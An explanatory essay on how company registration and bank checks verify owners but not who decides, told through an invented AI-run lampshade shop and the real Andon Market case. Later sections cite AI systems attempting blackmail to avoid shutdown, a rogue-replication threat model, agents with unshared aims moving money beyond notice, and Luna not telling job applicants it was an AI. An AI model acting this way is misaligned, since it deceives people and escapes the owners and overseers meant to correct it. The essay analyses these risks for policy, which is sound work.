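# Passive and deceived human owners as a gap in identity checks on businesses

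## What company registration and customer checks verify

Know your customer (KYC) rules require banks and payment firms to establish who a customer is before serving them. These rules are part of customer due diligence, which also covers the customer's owners, its expected business and continued monitoring. Governments impose these duties mainly to stop criminals from moving money anonymously. A company has no face or passport, so the checks have to identify a person behind it.

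The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. The definition also includes anyone with ultimate effective control over a company. National rules translate it into criteria a bank clerk can apply, usually a shareholding threshold and some test of management. Such rules are identity-based controls, meaning that they admit a business to registration, banking or payments once somebody has identified the named people behind it.

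Company registration and customer checks date from a time when the owners of a small firm, or people they hired, also ran it. An AI agent, which is an AI system that can send messages, make payments and take other actions over many steps without instruction at each one, can now do much of that work. Whether a bank would find out that an agent was doing it depends on what each check establishes and on what evidence. This is easiest to follow using the example of a single small company.

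In this invented example, Ruth Abney of Wilmington, Delaware, wants to sell replacement lampshades online. She forms Tern Hill Lampshades LLC, a limited liability company, which keeps the firm's debts separate from her own, and she owns all of it. She opens a business bank account, then an account with a payment firm so that customers can pay by card. Last, she connects an AI agent to the shop, the inbox and both accounts. The agent picks the stock, sets prices, answers complaints and pays suppliers. In this version, everything Ruth writes on every form is true.

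### Forming the company

To create Tern Hill, Ruth files a certificate of formation with the state of Delaware. It lists the company's name and the name and address of a registered agent, who accepts legal papers on the company's behalf. She may leave out the members and managers, and nobody at the state office asks her to prove who she is. Anyone can then find out that Tern Hill exists and where to serve a lawsuit on it, but Ruth may not appear in the public record.

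Company laws in other states, like Delaware's, generally did not require information about beneficial owners. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes the country's money-laundering rules, noted this in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the notice in which it issued the current rule for banks.

Congress tried to fill the gap left by the states with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. From 1 January 2024 the requirement covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, a Mayer Brown memorandum. Courts issued injunctions, and Treasury suspended enforcement against domestic companies in March 2025. An interim rule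 later that month exempted domestic companies, leaving only about 20,000 foreign companies covered. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN issued a final rule, effective three days later, that made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN would also delete what US persons had already filed.

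Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn FinCEN's exemption of US companies from beneficial ownership reporting. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* states that US companies remain exempt while the case runs, though a win for the states could bring the duty back. The states allege that FinCEN has released more than 99.9% of the entities that would otherwise report, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. Mayer Brown's figures support this, since they show that 20,000 of 32 million companies, or about 0.06%, must still report.

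Ruth sends FinCEN nothing about herself when she forms Tern Hill. When the owner is honest, as she is, the loss is smaller than the political debate suggests. A report under the Act would have been the company's own account of its owners and of the individuals with substantial control over it. Investigators could have compared that report with the statement given to the bank, which is useful when somebody lies about a name, but Ruth would have correctly named herself in both.

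### Opening the bank account

The August rule did not change banks' duties, and banks are now the main institutions that federal rules require to ask who owns a domestic company. They run two checks.

The first check is on the customer, Tern Hill. Under its customer identification program, the bank collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number and checks that the company exists, typically by using the formation papers or a commercial database. If Ruth had traded in her own name as a sole proprietor, she would have been the customer and the bank would not have needed a second check. FinCEN left sole proprietorships out of the owner rule because they have no separate legal existence for a person to hide behind.

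The second check is the beneficial-owner form, governed by 31 CFR 1010.230, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations). The rule has applied to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and certain futures firms since May 2018, and it defines a beneficial owner in two ways.

- **Ownership prong:** each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company's equity. There may be as many as four such people, or none.
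- **Control prong:** a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive, a managing member, or someone else who regularly performs similar functions. There must always be one.

FinCEN illustrated the difference between the ownership and control prongs with an imaginary firm that five siblings own in equal shares. Each holds 20 percent, which is below the 25 percent threshold, so nobody meets the ownership prong, and the bank records only the eldest, who is president, under the control prong. FinCEN considered a threshold of 10 percent but rejected it, partly because banks might then have had to identify as many as eleven people, and it noted that 25 percent matched the FATF standard. At Tern Hill, Ruth satisfies both prongs, so she writes her own name twice.

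FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, reissued in May 2026, say that the person identified under the control prong of the customer due diligence (CDD) rule should be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization runs and who will have access to a range of information about its day-to-day operations. Ruth fits this description because she is responsible for the business and can log in to check on it whenever she likes. Whether that amounts to control when an AI agent makes the decisions is a separate question, which FinCEN was not considering when it issued the rule in 2016. Several commenters did ask it to include "effective control" in the definition. FinCEN declined because it wanted a test that was easy to administer, though it acknowledged that its wording did not capture every concept of control. It noted that even one supporter of the broader test had conceded that effective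 control can be "difficult to determine".

For each person on the form, the bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and Social Security number or other government identification number. It then verifies the person's identity, for which a driver's licence or passport is enough. Unlike the ordinary rule for individual customers, this rule lets the bank accept a photocopy. The bank may also verify identity without documents, for instance by contacting the person, comparing the details with other records or checking references with another financial institution. It should also use the names to avoid dealing with people under US sanctions.

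All of this is evidence of Ruth's identity, not of whether she owns and runs Tern Hill. FinCEN explained in 2016 that verification in its proposed rule had meant confirming that the named individual exists, "and not his or her status as a beneficial owner". Some commenters had found the proposal unclear on this because it also expected a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knew the beneficial owner's true identity. FinCEN settled the matter by adding to the final rule that a bank "may rely on the information supplied by the legal entity customer" about who its owners are, unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. The FAQs add that a bank need not independently investigate the customer's ownership structure.

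The customer's certification is also limited. Whoever opens the account signs the form only "to the best of the individual's knowledge". Commenters had urged FinCEN to require a certification under penalty of perjury, a notary's stamp or a board resolution. FinCEN refused because it thought these steps would slow account opening without enough benefit to justify the delay. The signer might be an officer who has never met an indirect shareholder, and FinCEN thought it fair to have signers vouch only for what they know. This limit hardly matters in a new company like Tern Hill, where the owner generally opens the account herself.

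FinCEN intends the form to name the real owners. It has written that a company may not list a nominee, meaning someone who holds shares or an office on another person's behalf and on that person's instructions. But it relies on the company to comply, and the bank may accept the company's answer unless it has reason to doubt it.

FinCEN designed the check this way partly because it judged that the customer is generally the best source of information about its own owners, and usually the only one a bank has. Law enforcement agencies had also told FinCEN that a verified human name was valuable even when it was the wrong one, because that person might lead them to the true owner, and that a false form helped prosecutors show consciousness of guilt. The bank must therefore keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. If something goes wrong at Tern Hill, the police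 will have Ruth's address, which is useful even if she does not know what her shop has been doing.

### The payment account and the agent

31 CFR 1010.230 does not list payment processors among the institutions it covers. They still ask much the same questions, because the banks and card networks they rely on require it and because many processors have their own identification duties as money transmitters. Ruth will probably have to give Tern Hill's legal name and taxpayer number, her own details as its representative, the names of any large owners, a web address, a description of the goods and a bank account for the proceeds. The processor will usually check the numbers against government or commercial records and ask for an identity document if they don't match.

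The payment firm can see from the website that Tern Hill appears to sell lampshades, and it knows which bank account receives the takings. The bank may not have had these two facts. Like the bank, the payment firm relies on Ruth's statements about who owns and manages the business. A bank may rely on another financial institution's owner checks only if the reliance is reasonable, a federal functional regulator supervises that institution, and the institution certifies every year by contract that it has an anti-money-laundering program and will perform the checks. Ruth therefore gives several firms the same information, which can look like corroboration even though it all comes from her.

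Then she connects the agent. 31 CFR 1010.230 does not require her to tell the bank about it, or the bank to ask. The bank may ask anyway, since FinCEN describes its requirements as a minimum, and an institution that considers a customer risky may go well beyond them. But a compliance officer is unlikely to begin extra checks with a lampshade shop that has one owner, a clean identity document and a working website.

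### After the accounts open

Due diligence continues after the account is opened. A bank must understand the nature and purpose of the customer relationship, use that to build a risk profile, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions. The profile serves as a baseline, and FinCEN's examples of a departure from it are cross-border wire transfers for no apparent reason and a large, unexplained change in the volume of activity. When a bank notices such a departure, it must consider whether to report it. If the information affects the customer's risk, the bank must also update its records, including those on the owners.

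Monitoring therefore provides evidence about payments. If Tern Hill told the bank to expect card receipts and regular invoices from lampshade makers, an agent that produces card receipts and pays lampshade makers gives the bank no reason to ask questions.

The owner check records a customer's owners as of a single day. When a commenter worried in 2016 that banks would have to track every change in a customer's shareholders and management, FinCEN replied that the duty was "a snapshot, not a continuous obligation". Under FinCEN's FAQs, a bank does not have to ask about owners again during a routine periodic review unless a specific concern about risk has come up.

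Until this year the opening of each further account did oblige it to. On 13 February 2026 FinCEN issued an order that lets banks limit the owner check to three occasions:

1. when the company first opens an account with the institution;
2. when the institution learns of facts that would reasonably call the earlier information into question;
3. when its own risk-based procedures for continuing due diligence require it.

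In the third of these cases, a bank may reuse the information it already has if the customer confirms that it is still accurate. *More is Not Always Better* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that a spoken confirmation is enough if the bank keeps a record of it. The order is optional, so banks may continue to check at every account.

Suppose Ruth opens a savings account for Tern Hill six months after handing the shop over to the agent. Before the order, the bank would have had to identify the beneficial owners again, or at least have her confirm that the earlier form was still correct. It no longer has to do either. Little is lost in her case, because a new form would have listed the same name in both places and been as accurate as the first. Repeating the check was more useful for detecting a company that had changed owners without telling the bank.

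On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing the February order into the 2016 rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the existing rule and order continue to apply until a final rule takes effect, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). The ownership and control prongs would not change. FinCEN also repeated that verifying a person's identity differs from independently establishing that the person owns or controls the company, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* reports. Banks could obtain owner information from third parties, but the customer would still have to certify it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

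The proposal's additions mostly concern identity. Banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number as a beneficial owner's identifying number. The tax authority issues these numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The rule would also expressly permit banks to ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work. A bank that followed the amended rule would learn more about Ruth, but it would learn nothing more about how Tern Hill makes its decisions.

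### The same company in Britain or the European Union

A British Ruth would meet her first identity check much earlier. Companies House, the UK registrar, long accepted directors' names without proof. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, new directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing directors had to do so over the following year, when their company filed its annual confirmation statement. The duty also covers "people with significant control", the British counterpart of beneficial owners, who include anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. Most people verify online by matching their face to a photo document, and others go through an authorised agent such as an accountant.

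Checking directors' identities closes a gap that Delaware leaves open, because it makes registering an invented director or a stolen name much harder. The check establishes that the director is who she claims to be, but the registry still relies on the company's filing for evidence that she directs the company.

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply from 10 July 2027 and replace differing national laws with a single text. It sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent or more, like the American rule, but treats control through other means as a separate route to being a beneficial owner and does not stop at one named manager. Banks and other firms within its scope must identify the beneficial owners, take reasonable measures to verify their identity, and satisfy themselves that they understand the customer's ownership and control structure. This last requirement goes further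 than 31 CFR 1010.230. For Tern Hill, the structure would show Ruth at the top and nobody else.

The table sets the five American checks against the facts a stranger dealing with Tern Hill might want to know.

| Check | Tern Hill exists | Ruth is a real person | Ruth owns it | Ruth is in charge of it | Who makes its daily decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State registration | Yes, by the filing itself | No | No | No | No |
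| Bank's customer identification | Yes, from formation papers or databases | No | No | No | No |
| Beneficial-owner form | Not its purpose | Yes, from an identity document or other records | On Ruth's statement | On Ruth's statement | No |
| Payment firm's onboarding | Usually, from matching records | Usually, from matching records or a document | On Ruth's statement | On Ruth's statement | No |
| Later monitoring | Not its purpose | Only if doubts arise | Only if doubts arise | Only if doubts arise | No, though odd payments may prompt questions |

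## The argument that a verified owner need not be the one who decides

None of the five checks on Tern Hill establishes who makes its daily decisions. The bank can know who Ruth is and that she owns the company without knowing whether she is in charge of it. Identity, ownership and control usually coincided when the owner of a shop stood behind its counter, and a banker might assume that Ruth is in charge too, so the missing check hardly matters.

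### Four facts about a company

Four questions about a company can each have a different answer:

- Whom have the bank and the registry identified?
- Who owns the company, and so has a claim to its profits?
- Who has the legal power to direct it, through an office, votes or a contract?
- Who in fact decides what it buys, sells, promises and pays?

Long before AI, one person could own a company while another had power over it. Andres Knobel, who researches company ownership for the Tax Justice Network, an advocacy group, points out in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that people can control a company without holding any of its shares. An owner who hires somebody else to run the business may also keep power over it without making the actual decisions. The table shows three ways Ruth might arrange Tern Hill, including one with an invented manager called Daniel.

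| Arrangement | Identified | Owns it | Has legal power to direct it | Decides in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth runs the shop herself | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth hires Daniel to run it | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Daniel |
| Ruth hands it to the AI agent | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | The agent |

The bank could have the same form on file in all three arrangements. When the agent is in charge, Ruth is a passive owner, meaning a real owner who knows that an AI agent runs the business and leaves its decisions to the agent.

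### The premises

The argument for a gap in identity-based controls runs as follows:

1. The checks verify the identity of the people whom a company names.
2. The claim that one of those people controls the company rests largely on the company's own statement.
3. A person who holds an office or a legal power does not necessarily use it.
4. An honest owner can hold both while an AI agent makes the company's decisions.
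5. Passing the checks is therefore no evidence that a human makes them.

The premise about identity is accurate for the United States, where FinCEN separated a person's identity from her status as an owner, but it is too strong as a description of the international standard. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (March 2023) calls for reasonable measures to verify both who the beneficial owners are and that they have that status. The guidance is not binding, and Knobel and Meinzer (2016) had already complained in *Drilling down to the real owners* that "reasonable measures" is highly subjective. But even if a bank followed the guidance exactly, a clerk would ask for Tern Hill's operating agreement and see that Ruth owns the whole company and has the power to direct it. The clerk would then have verified three of the four facts and would still not know who sets the prices.

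Ruth has told the truth, so Tern Hill would pass even if Delaware sent an inspector to confirm every line of her form. The premise about self-declaration helps to explain how dishonest owners get through, but an honest owner like Ruth gets through because a person can have a power without using it.

That difference is familiar from ordinary companies, where some shareholders never vote and some directors sign whatever the accountant puts in front of them. It was still safe to infer that a human ran the company, because if the owner was not making the decisions, some other person had to be. That inference did not depend on identity checks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI systems can now make the decisions instead. They write that AI systems carrying out long tasks make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that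 this is the whole point of delegating to them.

Legal scholars had been discussing software-run companies for some years, though mostly in a more radical form than Tern Hill. According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), Lynn LoPucki built on work by Shawn Bayern to argue that a Delaware company need not have an ordinary manager. In 2019 John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller wrote of "self-driving" companies and Martin Petrin of a "leaderless entity". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises LoPucki's worry that algorithms could operate through legal entities beyond the effective reach of regulation.

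Some dispute that the law already permits a company with no people in it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats a company without any legal person as owner or manager as requiring a change in the law. The dispute does not affect Tern Hill, because Ruth is still its owner and manager. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but that rule governs who may hold the office, so a director who approves whatever an agent proposes still satisfies it.

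The conclusion that passing is "no evidence" that humans run a company is slightly too strong. Suppose that 1,000 companies apply for bank accounts. People run 940 of them, agents run 50 for honest owners, and agents run 10 under forged identities. The bank admits every company with genuine documents and catches eight of the ten forgeries. On these invented figures, agents run 6 percent of the applicants (60 of 1,000) and 5.2 percent of the companies the bank admits (52 of 992). Passing is therefore very weak evidence that humans run a company, and only because the bank caught some forgeries. The conclusion does hold in a narrower form. Passing cannot help anyone tell the 50 companies that agents run for honest owners from the 940 that people run, because both groups pass at the same rate.

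### Why the form always yields a human name

The international standard has a further feature that keeps an agent out of the records. FATF sets out a sequence for banks to follow when they look for a company's beneficial owner:

1. The bank identifies anyone with a controlling ownership interest, which a country may define as, for example, more than 25 percent.
2. If nobody has such an interest, or the bank doubts that the person who has it is the real owner, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means.
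3. If that search also fails, the bank identifies the person who holds the position of senior managing official.

Almost every company has someone with a senior title, so the bank's search ends with a person's name even when the bank hasn't found who controls the company. Even if a bank learned about Ruth's agent, it would have no place to record it, because FATF's definition covers only natural persons.

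In Ruth's case the search ends almost at once, because she owns everything and the bank has no reason to doubt it. The fallback would apply if she sold Tern Hill to ten friends in equal shares and stayed on as manager in title only, with the agent still doing the work. Each friend's 10 percent would be well below the threshold, so a bank that found no other controlling person would record Ruth, who by then would neither own nor run the company.

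Knobel and Meinzer objected to the fallback. They argued that somebody always has the right to appoint or remove a company's chief executive, so a search that finds nobody has stopped too early. In their example of a start-up with eleven equal shareholders and an employee as chief executive, they concluded that at least ten of the shareholders should count as beneficial owners. They also feared that banks would use the fallback when a customer had merely failed to supply documents, and that nominees with a manager's title would be recorded as owners.

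Rule-makers have since dealt with part of this complaint. FATF now wants the manager's entry to show the manager's position, and it states that the fallback does not change who counts as a beneficial owner. The EU goes further in *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), Article 22 of the regulation that applies from July 2027. A bank that has exhausted all possible means of identification, or that doubts the people it has found are the beneficial owners, must record that it identified no beneficial owner. It must then identify all the senior managing officials. For such companies, a separate 2024 EU law requires the central register to include a statement, with a justification, that there is no beneficial owner or that none could be determined. A draft from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, *Article 13 Information on senior managing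 officials* (2026), proposes that banks collect the same information on these managers as on owners.

With these changes, somebody who looked up the company that Ruth sold to her friends could learn that she is its manager and that the bank found no controlling owner. This would be an improvement for an investigator tracing money. But the investigator would probably assume that Ruth runs the company, and nothing in the new entries would suggest otherwise.

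### Knobel's four cases

Knobel applied the idea of beneficial ownership to AI in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, which the Tax Justice Network published in May 2025. He distinguished four cases:

1. A human registers and controls the company but uses AI to create a fake identity for the paperwork.
2. A human controls the company, and AI automates its registration.
3. A human registers the company but allows only AI to control it.
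4. AI both registers and controls the company, with no human involvement.

Knobel did not think fake identities or automated registration created a new kind of problem. He compared a fake identity to a nominee, and automated registration to producing shelf companies, which people set up in advance to sell later. In both cases somebody is still in control, and the difficulty is finding out who.

Identity checks are more likely to stop a company that AI registers and controls by itself than to stop Tern Hill, though the former sounds more alarming. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Knobel observed that most countries' procedures for forming a company implicitly require a person. The British form, for instance, asks for the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an AI agent has no official way to acquire either. It would have to forge an identity,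 impersonate somebody, buy a shelf company or hire a nominee. A bank or registry has some chance of detecting a forgery. Ruth's company, which a human registered and an AI runs, involves no false documents and would pass even a flawless identity check.

Knobel made his strongest claim about companies like hers. He considered an AI that makes decisions with "substantial autonomy", in ways that even its developers cannot predict, explain or control. He argued that a founder with no technical background who only paid for such a service would have no actual influence over the company's decisions, and so could not reasonably count as its beneficial owner on the basis of control. He contrasted this with a smart contract, a program that carries out fixed instructions such as buying gold whenever the price falls below a set amount. In that case, he argued, the person who gave the instructions still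 controls the company. Knobel added that the law might take a "shortcut" and treat the founder as the beneficial owner because of ownership alone.

The shortcut is already the rule in Ruth's case, because both FATF and FinCEN treat somebody who owns an entire company as its beneficial owner, whoever makes the decisions. Knobel's claim is therefore relevant only to the second place where she wrote her name, under the control prong.

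Even there, he infers too quickly that an owner who cannot predict the agent has no influence over it. A restaurant owner may be unable to predict what the chef will cook tonight, but she can tell him to stop serving oysters. Ruth chose the agent's task, can forbid it to sell anything above a certain price, and can disconnect it. Most shop owners would have less influence than the author of a smart contract but more than Knobel's founder, who has none. Knobel's claim is also hard to reconcile with his work with Meinzer in 2016, when they maintained that the power to appoint or remove a chief executive amounts to control. By that standard, Ruth controls Tern Hill for as long as she can replace the agent.

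### Control as the power to intervene

This is the most serious objection to the argument, and a good deal of law supports it. An investor who buys a hotel and hires a manager may not know the price of a room, but she still controls the hotel because she can replace the manager. British law counts a person as having significant control if she has the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. Knobel and Meinzer quoted draft British guidance whose examples of the decisions that matter included changing the nature of the business, taking on more debt, and appointing or removing the chief executive, but not choosing stock or answering complaints.

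The purpose of the rules supports the same reading. FATF's definition refers to "ultimate" control because investigators want to reach the person at the top. If control meant making the daily decisions, a drug trafficker could keep his name off the form by hiring a manager.

In some ways Ruth has a firmer hold over her agent than the investor has over a manager, because she owes it no notice or severance pay and it cannot sue her for dismissing it. She also keeps the profits. Similarly, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes an imaginary company, Parent, that creates an AI called Orphan and profits whether Orphan is regarded as an asset or an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, legal responsibility for a company ultimately remains tied to identifiable humans. On this view, the bank has identified the right person and does not need to know how her lampshades are priced.

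The objection is right about who belongs on the form. Ruth was right to put her name under the control prong, and the premises above don't imply that her form was false. But the comparison with the investor leaves out the hotel manager. A human manager still runs the hotel when the investor stops paying attention, and can notice a blocked fire exit, refuse an illegal instruction and go to prison. No human is running Tern Hill when Ruth stops paying attention. Her power to intervene is then the only way anyone inside the company can correct it, so it matters a great deal whether she is in a position to use it.

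Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what such a position requires. They were writing about people who supervise high-risk AI systems, and applying their work to company owners is an extension of it, but the underlying problem is the same. A supervisor can reliably reduce risk, they argue, only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** some action open to her would make a relevant difference.
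- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose the action.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on that action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same conditions and adds practical advice on designing interfaces. Applied to an owner, the conditions require knowing what the agent is doing, understanding it, and being able and willing to stop it.

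Ruth knows that an agent runs her shop, since she connected it herself. A deceived owner, who holds a false belief about who runs the business or what it does, may not know this. Ruth also needs to know when something has gone wrong, but the agent reads the inbox and answers the complaints. If forty customers write to say that their lampshades scorched, their messages go to the agent that chose the lampshades. Unless she checks for herself, she may first hear of the problem from her bank or a lawyer's letter.

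Ruth's access to the business's records does not guarantee that she understands them. She can log in to the shop and both accounts whenever she likes and see orders, invoices and a balance. But to see the danger in the scorched lampshades, she would have to recognise that the agent had switched to a cheaper supplier whose shades cannot stand the heat of an ordinary bulb. The invoice would show her the lower price but not this weakness. Sterz and colleagues require only that the supervisor know enough to achieve her aims. An owner who had sold lampshades for ten years might well know enough, but someone who opened the shop because an agent could run it might not.

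Whether Ruth can stop the agent depends on how she tries. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A message asking the agent to stop could be one, because it works only if the agent complies. Revoking the agent's access to the bank account does not depend on its compliance. The identity check helps here, because the bank knows who she is and will act on her instructions. But paid orders would still need filling, and suppliers would still expect their money. If she does not know how the shop works, stopping the agent may mean closing the business, which she will hesitate to do.

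Willingness is the hardest of the conditions to judge from outside. Ruth has every reason to stop an agent that loses money, but less reason to look closely at one that makes money by posting invented reviews. Her attention may also lapse, a problem Sterz and colleagues discuss under self-control. They describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anybody's mind would wander. A lampshade shop that has run smoothly for eight months is likely to have much the same effect on its owner.

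Research on human oversight gives some support to these doubts, though none of it concerns company owners. Sterz and colleagues report that people often rely too heavily on automated systems and miss their errors, but that human operators did catch errors in other studies. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, so it cannot show how well Ruth would perform, but it does suggest that people with only a nominal role may not see the outcome as theirs to prevent.

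Many human investors would fail these conditions too, and nobody concludes that their companies are out of control. But the hotel manager can meet the conditions when the investor does not, whereas at Tern Hill only Ruth can. If she reads the complaints every Friday and knows how to cut off the agent's access, her power is real and the objection fits her case. If she has not logged in since the spring, her power is mostly formal, though she would have filled in the bank's form the same way.

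### When the gap matters

For ordinary crime, the gap is small. If a person uses Tern Hill to launder money, that person wants the proceeds and fears prison, and police can start from Ruth's verified name and follow the payments. It makes little difference to the police whether an agent or a clerk sent the invoices. The rules were written for this situation and would work about as well as before.

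An agent's honest mistakes are different, because there may be nobody who intends or notices them. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who accepts an AI assistant's offer to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant and the other AI systems it calls on end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network, and the householder learns of this three months later, when two FBI agents come to the door. At Tern Hill, too, the identity check would give injured customers somebody to hold responsible, but the shop would still go on selling lampshades that scorch for just as many months.

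The gap matters most if an agent pursues aims that its owner does not share. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways for the law to identify AI agents. Thin identification, which they liken to KYC rules, ties an AI's actions to a human. Thick identification picks out the AI itself as a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can act on it directly. They think the law will need both, because an agent's goals emerge from training, prompts and stored memories that no human fully controls. As evidence that those goals can go wrong, they cite experiments in which AI systems, under particular conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Knobel argued in ACAMS Today that no penalty may be severe enough to deter an autonomous agent, since it cannot go to jail.

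METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described a danger of this kind in its 2024 rogue replication threat model. The model concerns AI agents that operate outside human control, earn money, acquire computing power and run more copies of themselves. METR presented this as a possibility, at a time when agents were much less capable than those of 2026.

An agent with such aims would need a way to receive and spend money. A bank might catch it opening an account under a forged identity, but if it already ran a business for a passive owner, it would have a genuine company, a working bank account and a plausible reason for most of its payments. The bank could still reach Ruth, and she could tell the bank to close the account. That would help only if somebody noticed before the agent had moved the money to accounts she did not know about.

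## Owners who let an AI agent run the business

Ruth is a passive owner whether she reads the complaints every Friday or has not logged in since the spring. What varies is how much of the business she still sees. There are roughly four degrees of passivity:

- **Approving each act:** the agent proposes every order, price and reply, and nothing happens until Ruth accepts it.
- **Approving exceptions:** the agent acts alone within limits. Anything larger or stranger stops at an approval step, a point at which a payment waits until a human accepts it.
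- **Reading reports:** the agent acts alone, and Ruth learns afterwards what it did.
- **Doing nothing:** Ruth takes the profits and does not look.

The scorched lampshades show how Ruth's degree of involvement affects what she finds out. If she approves every act, she sees the change of supplier before it happens, although it will look like a saving. If she approves only payments above $500, she may never see it, because an agent that buys forty shades a week at $11 each spends $440 at a time. If she only reads reports, she depends on the agent, which writes them at Tern Hill. It could truthfully report that returns rose by 3 percent without telling her that the shades were burning. If she does nothing, she first learns of the problem from the lawyer.

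An owner can also supervise payments strictly but complaints carelessly, or read every proposal before approving it at first and approve them unread a few months later.

### Andon Market

The best-documented business run this way is a shop in San Francisco. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see where they fail. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They then gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

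Luna made most of the choices a shopkeeper makes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected that knowing would put good candidates off. It also found painters through Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, and it applied for a loan, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

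In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a reply to sceptics posted 13 days after the opening, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It said that week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment and changed the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. It said it turned to "the Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs, when a tool broke or it was unsure of its strategy.

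Luna's own statements are unreliable, however. The shop does not sell tea, but Luna explained in a phone interview with NBC News why a particular brand of tea suited it. Luna admitted the mistake by email within minutes, Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports. The humans' accounts are better evidence of Luna's independence. Petersson told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Andon Labs was therefore an owner that approved only exceptional spending. That is compatible with Luna's post, since greeting cards are not a significant purchase.

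The company also kept every legal role that matters to a landlord, an employee or a tax office. It obtained the lease and the permits. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and then adding "For now." If Luna cancels a shift, humans at the company sort out the pay. Luna's post lists a bank account among the tools Luna has. Andon Labs presumably holds the account, because an agent cannot pass a bank's checks in its own name.

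| Part of the business | Who held it in law | Who decided | What humans still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease and permits | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Card and bank account | Presumably Andon Labs | Luna, for routine spending | Approved significant purchases |
| Stock, prices and hours | Andon Labs, as owner of the shop | Luna | Unpacked and shelved the goods |
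| Hiring and shifts | Andon Labs, as employer | Luna | Employed the staff and handled their pay |
| Dismissal in August | Andon Labs, as employer | Luna recommended it after prompting | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

Customers of Andon Market might have thought that its AI agent, Luna, owned the shop. In the weeks before Mother's Day, the shop's homepage advertised "San Francisco's first AI-owned retail store", and Luna wrote there that it was the owner. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* presented Luna as the shop's chief executive. An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot own a shop, so the ownership claim was false, though press coverage made the real owner easy to find. If a less famous shop made the same claim, an injured customer would have more trouble working out whom to sue.

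#### Mistakes, and who caught them

Many of Luna's errors were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. It chose a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and had to email everyone to ask who could come in.

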